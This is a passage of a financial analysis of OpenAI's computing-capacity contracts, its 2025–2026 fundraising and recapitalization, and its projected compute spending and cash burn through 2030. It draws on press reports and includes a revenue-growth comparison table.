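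### The contracts and the capacity behind them

OpenAI has signed most of its largest contracts with three cloud providers.

- **Oracle.** In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 GW of capacity with Oracle as part of Stargate, as Jaiswal (2025) reported. By September 2026 its contracts with the company came to 6 GW.
- **Microsoft.** OpenAI committed in October 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. The companies have not said over what period.
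- **Amazon.** OpenAI has expanded an earlier cloud agreement to $138 billion over eight years, according to 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The agreement includes 2 GW of capacity using Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

With Tunguz's $300 billion for Oracle, the three come to $688 billion, more than the whole February forecast, although part of the spending falls after 2030. Tunguz added up all the hardware and cloud deals OpenAI had announced by late 2025 and got $1.15 trillion for 2025–2035. His total is $250 billion less than Altman's, even though it covers a longer period. Either OpenAI had commitments it had not announced, or "committed" included some capacity it had not yet contracted for.

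OpenAI has kept signing deals. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) describes an agreement in August for up to roughly 8 GW at a complex in Pike County, Ohio. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, gives 10 GW for what appears to be the same project, perhaps because it describes the whole campus. The newest contract is much smaller. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply 457 MW of capacity with AMD chips over six years.

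OpenAI also plans a 3.2 GW site in Georgia at a cost of $30 billion, according to *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026). That is $9.4 billion a gigawatt, a fifth of the October average. The Georgia figure most likely leaves out the chips, which usually cost far more than the buildings and power equipment. Reported costs for different sites are comparable only if all of them include the chips or none do.

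Little of this capacity is running yet. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's total at about 1.9 GW in 2025, up from 0.6 GW in 2024 and 0.2 GW in 2023. The 2025 total is about 6% of the 30 GW that Altman announced. Most of the 6 GW from Oracle was still in development in September 2026, according to 鲍 and 张. In Ohio, the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the agreement's maximum, should start running by 2028.

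OpenAI faces constraints besides money. 鲍 and 张 report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom AI chip, plans to deploy 1.3 GW of it in its 2027 financial year, but said the timing would depend on land, power and finished buildings. Data centres under contract may therefore start operating later than planned, even if OpenAI can pay.

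Local opposition is another obstacle. OpenAI offered commitments to residents near the Georgia site to avoid the resistance other projects had met. In November 2026, days after the US midterm elections, it promised to change how it builds data centres and published a "community compact" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*).

Some plans have also lapsed. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes a market in which new partnerships form while old ones fade. The trade site Compute Forecast, a weaker source than the others here, linked the August departure of OpenAI's data centre chief, Chris Malone, to a shift from Stargate towards leasing cloud capacity. The leases and cloud contracts of 2026 fit that account. Stargate is now only one of several ways OpenAI gets computing capacity, so the project's $500 billion figure is a poor measure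 of what the company is buying.

### Whether demand justifies the plans

OpenAI's position has hardly changed since the letter, in which Altman complained of having to limit usage. In November 2025 a spokesman said that demand for AI exceeded the supply of compute and that every dollar of infrastructure spending went to serving users. The New York Times' source said in September 2026 that OpenAI still felt very short of compute, although its capacity had roughly tripled in 2025.

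The cost of running OpenAI's models for users, not counting training, quadrupled in 2025, according to a report in The Information that Babu and Rooprai cite. In February 2026 OpenAI reported 1.6 million weekly users of Codex, its coding agent, more than triple the number at the start of the year. Agents like Codex can work for a long time on a single request, so demand for compute can grow much faster than the number of users.

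Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has agreed to compute deals worth $517 billion, according to a report in The Information. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, compared that figure with OpenAI's $750 billion. If OpenAI is misjudging the market, this is some evidence that Anthropic is too. The two companies' plans are not independent, because each has reason to fear running short of computing power while the other has enough. Both could overbuild as a result.

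Sceptics have some evidence too. OpenAI reportedly missed an internal target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, writes that questions were emerging about whether revenue could keep up with $600 billion of compute. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, notes a worry that the investments are too large. Fortune reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was also spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity for demand it could not yet foresee.

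Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. MyJoyOnline reports criticism that circular deals like this make growth look stronger than it is. The criticism does not apply to actual usage, which has grown quickly, but it does make the size of the contracts weaker evidence that customers want the capacity.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods and prices. OpenAI can be short of compute today and still have ordered too much for 2030, since most of the new capacity has yet to open. A shortage at current prices is also weak evidence of demand at prices that would cover the cost, particularly when many people use ChatGPT for free. In a forecast in Fortune (2025), HSBC did not expect OpenAI to be profitable by 2030, even though it expected the company's consumer base to grow from 10% of the world's adults in 2025 to 44% by then.

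It is also unclear how much of the capacity OpenAI must take if demand is lower than expected. The Ohio agreement is for "up to" roughly 8 GW, and Tunguz assumed that payments under several other contracts would start small and rise only as sites opened. OpenAI may be able to slow or drop some of the later stages, but this would be much harder with data centres that its partners have already built for it.

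## Who pays for the computing power

Altman wrote in his letter that changing to ordinary shares would help OpenAI get resources, but he gave no evidence. Investors' contracts provide some evidence, because one contract made a specified amount of money depend on the change.

### What investors required in 2025

SoftBank had signed its contract five weeks before the letter. It and its co-investors would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The December payment would drop to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", normally by the end of the year. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits. OpenAI's waterfall paid investors up to their caps and then the nonprofit, so SoftBank's condition concerned the profit cap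 and did not mention who controlled the company.

Journalists often described the condition more loosely, as a requirement that OpenAI become a for-profit company, which would have meant that Altman's decision to keep the nonprofit in charge put $20 billion at risk. But by 7 May Altman was saying that SoftBank still intended to invest up to $30 billion, its own share of the round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). A week later SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters that "nothing has really changed", NBC DFW reported. He repeated that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year.

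SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, required a change to the equity but was content to leave control unchanged, which weakens part of OpenAI's case for the December 2024 plan.

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion and was the biggest holdout among investors, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Said to Be Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were negotiating how much of the new company Microsoft would own and whether it could use OpenAI's technology after 2030, when its existing rights would run out.

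OpenAI and Microsoft settled in October. Microsoft supported the recapitalization and received a stake worth about $135 billion, nearly ten times what it had invested by May. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's computing contracts before other suppliers could.

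SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025. With $11 billion from co-investors, the round came to $41 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### The money raised in 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon was to supply $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) put the total at $122 billion and the company's value, including that money, at $852 billion. More than $3 billion came from individuals investing through their banks.

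OpenAI called the $122 billion "committed capital" and did not receive all of it at once. Amazon said it would invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion when "certain conditions are met". Filings described by GeekWire show that the $35 billion commitment lapses if the companies' collaboration agreement ends. More than a quarter of the round therefore depended on the companies' commercial relationship as well as on Amazon's view of OpenAI's shares.

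Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power or chips to OpenAI, accounted for $80 billion of the $122 billion. SoftBank is mainly an investor, but its subsidiary SB Energy develops data centres for OpenAI. At most $12 billion, a tenth of the total, came from investors other than these three, including Microsoft, which is also a supplier, and many conventional investors such as BlackRock, Fidelity and Temasek.

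In June OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The company said it had not chosen a date and that "it may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In August Friar, the finance chief, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up.

OpenAI returned to private investors in September, seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). A month later, it had cut the target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI stocks, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). By 1 December, the round was still open, the target valuation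 had fallen to $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI expected its IPO in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). That IPO date is later than earlier hopes for 2026, but it fits what Friar had told staff.

Reports differ on how much of the smaller round OpenAI has raised. CNBC reported $15 billion in mid-November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). CNBC may have counted promises that were not yet binding. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

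### Whether the new structure brought in the money

The recapitalization released some money, because without it SoftBank and its co-investors could have withheld $20 billion. Nolan (2025) wrote that people saw the ability to issue traditional equity as critical to OpenAI's further fundraising, and an IPO of capped-profit interests is hard to imagine. The next round was also three times the size of SoftBank's.

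But much else had changed between the two rounds. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to $2 billion a month in March 2026, and its largest new investors had their own reasons to want it to keep buying. Investors were also enthusiastic before the recapitalization. In October 2025 they bought $6.6 billion of shares from current and former employees at a company valuation of $500 billion, as O'Brien (2025), in *Sam Altman on AI bubble*, reported. (They probably expected the cap to go, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.)

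Amazon's investment may be partly due to the Microsoft agreement, in which Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and not only to the new shares. The investment came with a cloud contract, which would have been more awkward to negotiate while Microsoft held that right. The right did not rule out other suppliers entirely, since OpenAI signed with Oracle in July 2025.

The best comparison is with the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI had the same structure as in March but demand for its shares was much weaker. Investors objected to the price and to how much cash the company needed. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, raised more than $100 billion in its IPO in November, although at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected. This evidence suggests that the recapitalization removed an obstacle, but that investment then depended on OpenAI's growth, the price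 of its shares and the state of the market.

### How the bill is divided

Even if the current round reaches $20 billion, OpenAI will have raised at most $142 billion from new shares in 2026. That is a sixth of the $856 billion compute bill it forecast in July for the years to 2030. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and the partners who build data centres.

**Customers** paid OpenAI about $13 billion in 2025, but the company lost about $21 billion, according to TechSpot. Its cost of revenue, which includes much of the cost of running models for users, was $7.5 billion. Customers' payments covered that cost but were not enough to cover research as well, for which OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion. Sacra, a market research firm, estimates that revenue then rose to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second.

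**Lenders** have put little into OpenAI directly. In March 2026 the company had an undrawn credit line of about $4.7 billion, and the investment site Augment lists its reported debt as zero. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating and would find it expensive to borrow on the scale it needs, so its partners borrow instead.

Partners pay for construction up front. OpenAI will lease the Ohio campus from SB Energy for up to 20 years, with Nvidia as the only chip supplier for the initial phase. Because lenders would normally worry about whether OpenAI could pay rent for that long, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion, Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. The guarantee lets lenders rely on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's, as The Next Web explained in *Nvidia may guarantee $250bn so OpenAI can afford the data centre* while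 the companies were still negotiating the plan.

In the long run, customers have to cover the cost, because partners need rent, lenders need interest, and shareholders expect profits. How these three groups split the bill mainly determines who loses money if customers pay less than OpenAI expects.

### The projection of July 2026

In the July presentation, OpenAI also forecast revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, with cash burn of $278 billion over the five years, according to Stan. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than its business brings in.

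If OpenAI pays the whole $856 billion in cash by the end of 2030, investors or lenders have to fund $278 billion of it, the amount of the cash burn. The other $578 billion must come from revenue left after all other costs.

Stan does not give revenue for the years in between, but assuming a steady growth rate gives a rough estimate. Revenue has to grow by about 77% a year to get from $36 billion to $350 billion. The table compares this with growth of 50% a year, which would be very fast for a company of this size.

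| Year | Revenue at 77% growth | Revenue at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $36 billion | $36 billion |
| 2027 | $64 billion | $54 billion |
| 2028 | $112 billion | $81 billion |
| 2029 | $198 billion | $122 billion |
| 2030 | $350 billion | $182 billion |
| Total | $760 billion | $475 billion |

At 77% growth, spending $578 billion of the $760 billion in revenue on compute would leave $182 billion, or 24%, for staff, marketing and everything else. In 2025, sales and marketing alone took 44% of revenue. OpenAI could afford this if those costs grew much more slowly than its sales, or if revenue rose faster in the early years. But the budget is tight enough to suggest that OpenAI does not plan to pay the full $856 billion in cash by 2030.

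At 50% growth, OpenAI would take in $285 billion less. If it still spent as planned, its cash burn would double to about $563 billion. It would presumably scale back its plans first, but long leases limit how much it could cut.

Partner financing can reduce the amount OpenAI needs by 2030. If a partner spent $40 billion on a data centre that opened at the start of 2028, and OpenAI repaid this evenly over 20 years, the rent would be $2 billion a year, ignoring interest and the partner's profit. By the end of 2030 OpenAI would have paid $6 billion and would still owe $34 billion. If the $856 billion includes the full construction cost, OpenAI would need only $6 billion of that $40 billion in cash by then. If partners financed $200 billion that OpenAI had not repaid by the end of 2030, the amount needed from revenue would fall from $578 billion to $378 billion. OpenAI would have to pay the $200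 billion later, plus interest and the partners' profit.

If the $856 billion instead consists only of payments OpenAI will make by 2030, it already includes the rent, and the $578 billion figure does not change. The published description, "computing power and infrastructure", fits either reading.

Stan attributes the recent changes in the forecasts to partner financing. Between May and July, projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though the compute bill was well above its February level. Higher sales forecasts may also have helped, since they make the same spending look more affordable without bringing in any new money. In November 2025, Fortune reported a forecast of about $200 billion in revenue for 2030. The forecast had risen to over $280 billion by February 2026 and to $350 billion by July.

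New shares cover about half of the projected cash burn. If OpenAI receives all of the $122 billion and completes the $20 billion round, it will still need about $136 billion by 2030, minus any cash it held at the start of 2026. Anthropic's IPO shows that a single offering can raise most of that amount.

### Suppliers as investors

In the circular deals that critics object to, Nvidia in effect exchanges chips for OpenAI's shares. This can be a good exchange if OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough to make the shares valuable.

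In July 2026 Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio project and a separate plan to finance $350 billion of chip purchases. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described a profitable supplier supporting customers that lose money, and warned of risks to the wider financial system. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would at the same time lose a major customer, lose the value of its OpenAI shares and have to pay under the guarantee.

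Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered that the company was helping to "unlock a very large pool of independent capital" and might support up to 25% of a project, Fortune (2026) reported. The final guarantee of $105 billion is about a fifth of the campus's estimated $500 billion cost, and $145 billion less than the figure discussed in July. The smaller guarantee limits Nvidia's risk, but other lenders and investors have to carry more of the project's risk as a result.

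Some of OpenAI's other partners were already heavily indebted. Fortune (2025) put partners' debt at $96 billion in November 2025 and reported that the cost of insuring bonds against default had risen since late September. It had more than doubled for Oracle, to about 1% of the insured amount a year, and had reached about 6.4% for CoreWeave. Both companies have other customers and other problems, so OpenAI only partly explains these costs. But partners that pay more to borrow will eventually charge more rent or build less.

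In September 2025, Altman responded to talk of a bubble by saying that there would be "booms and busts" and that OpenAI would itself "make some dumb capital allocations". He said that companies that invest too little also lose revenue, and that AI would bring unprecedented economic growth over the long run. He may well be right about that, but OpenAI has to pay rent for its computing power every year, and a company that is right about the technology can still run out of money during a bust.

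Friar's reply was more specific. She told staff in August 2026 that the $122 billion gave OpenAI flexibility over when to go public, and she called the IPO "another fundraise" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). She also showed them figures for fast revenue growth. These answer the sceptics better than Altman did, because revenue grew between the first two quarters of 2026 at an annual rate of about 90%, faster than the forecast requires. But OpenAI would have to keep up nearly that pace until 2030 while competing with Anthropic, which overtook it on revenue in the second quarter and made a small operating profit as OpenAI's losses widened.

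Later events have supported her point about flexibility less well. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that within about a month OpenAI was discussing another private round. Investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, and the company wanted $1.5 trillion. Seeking money doesn't prove that OpenAI needed it urgently, and the March round was large, but OpenAI has since accepted a smaller target and a lower price.
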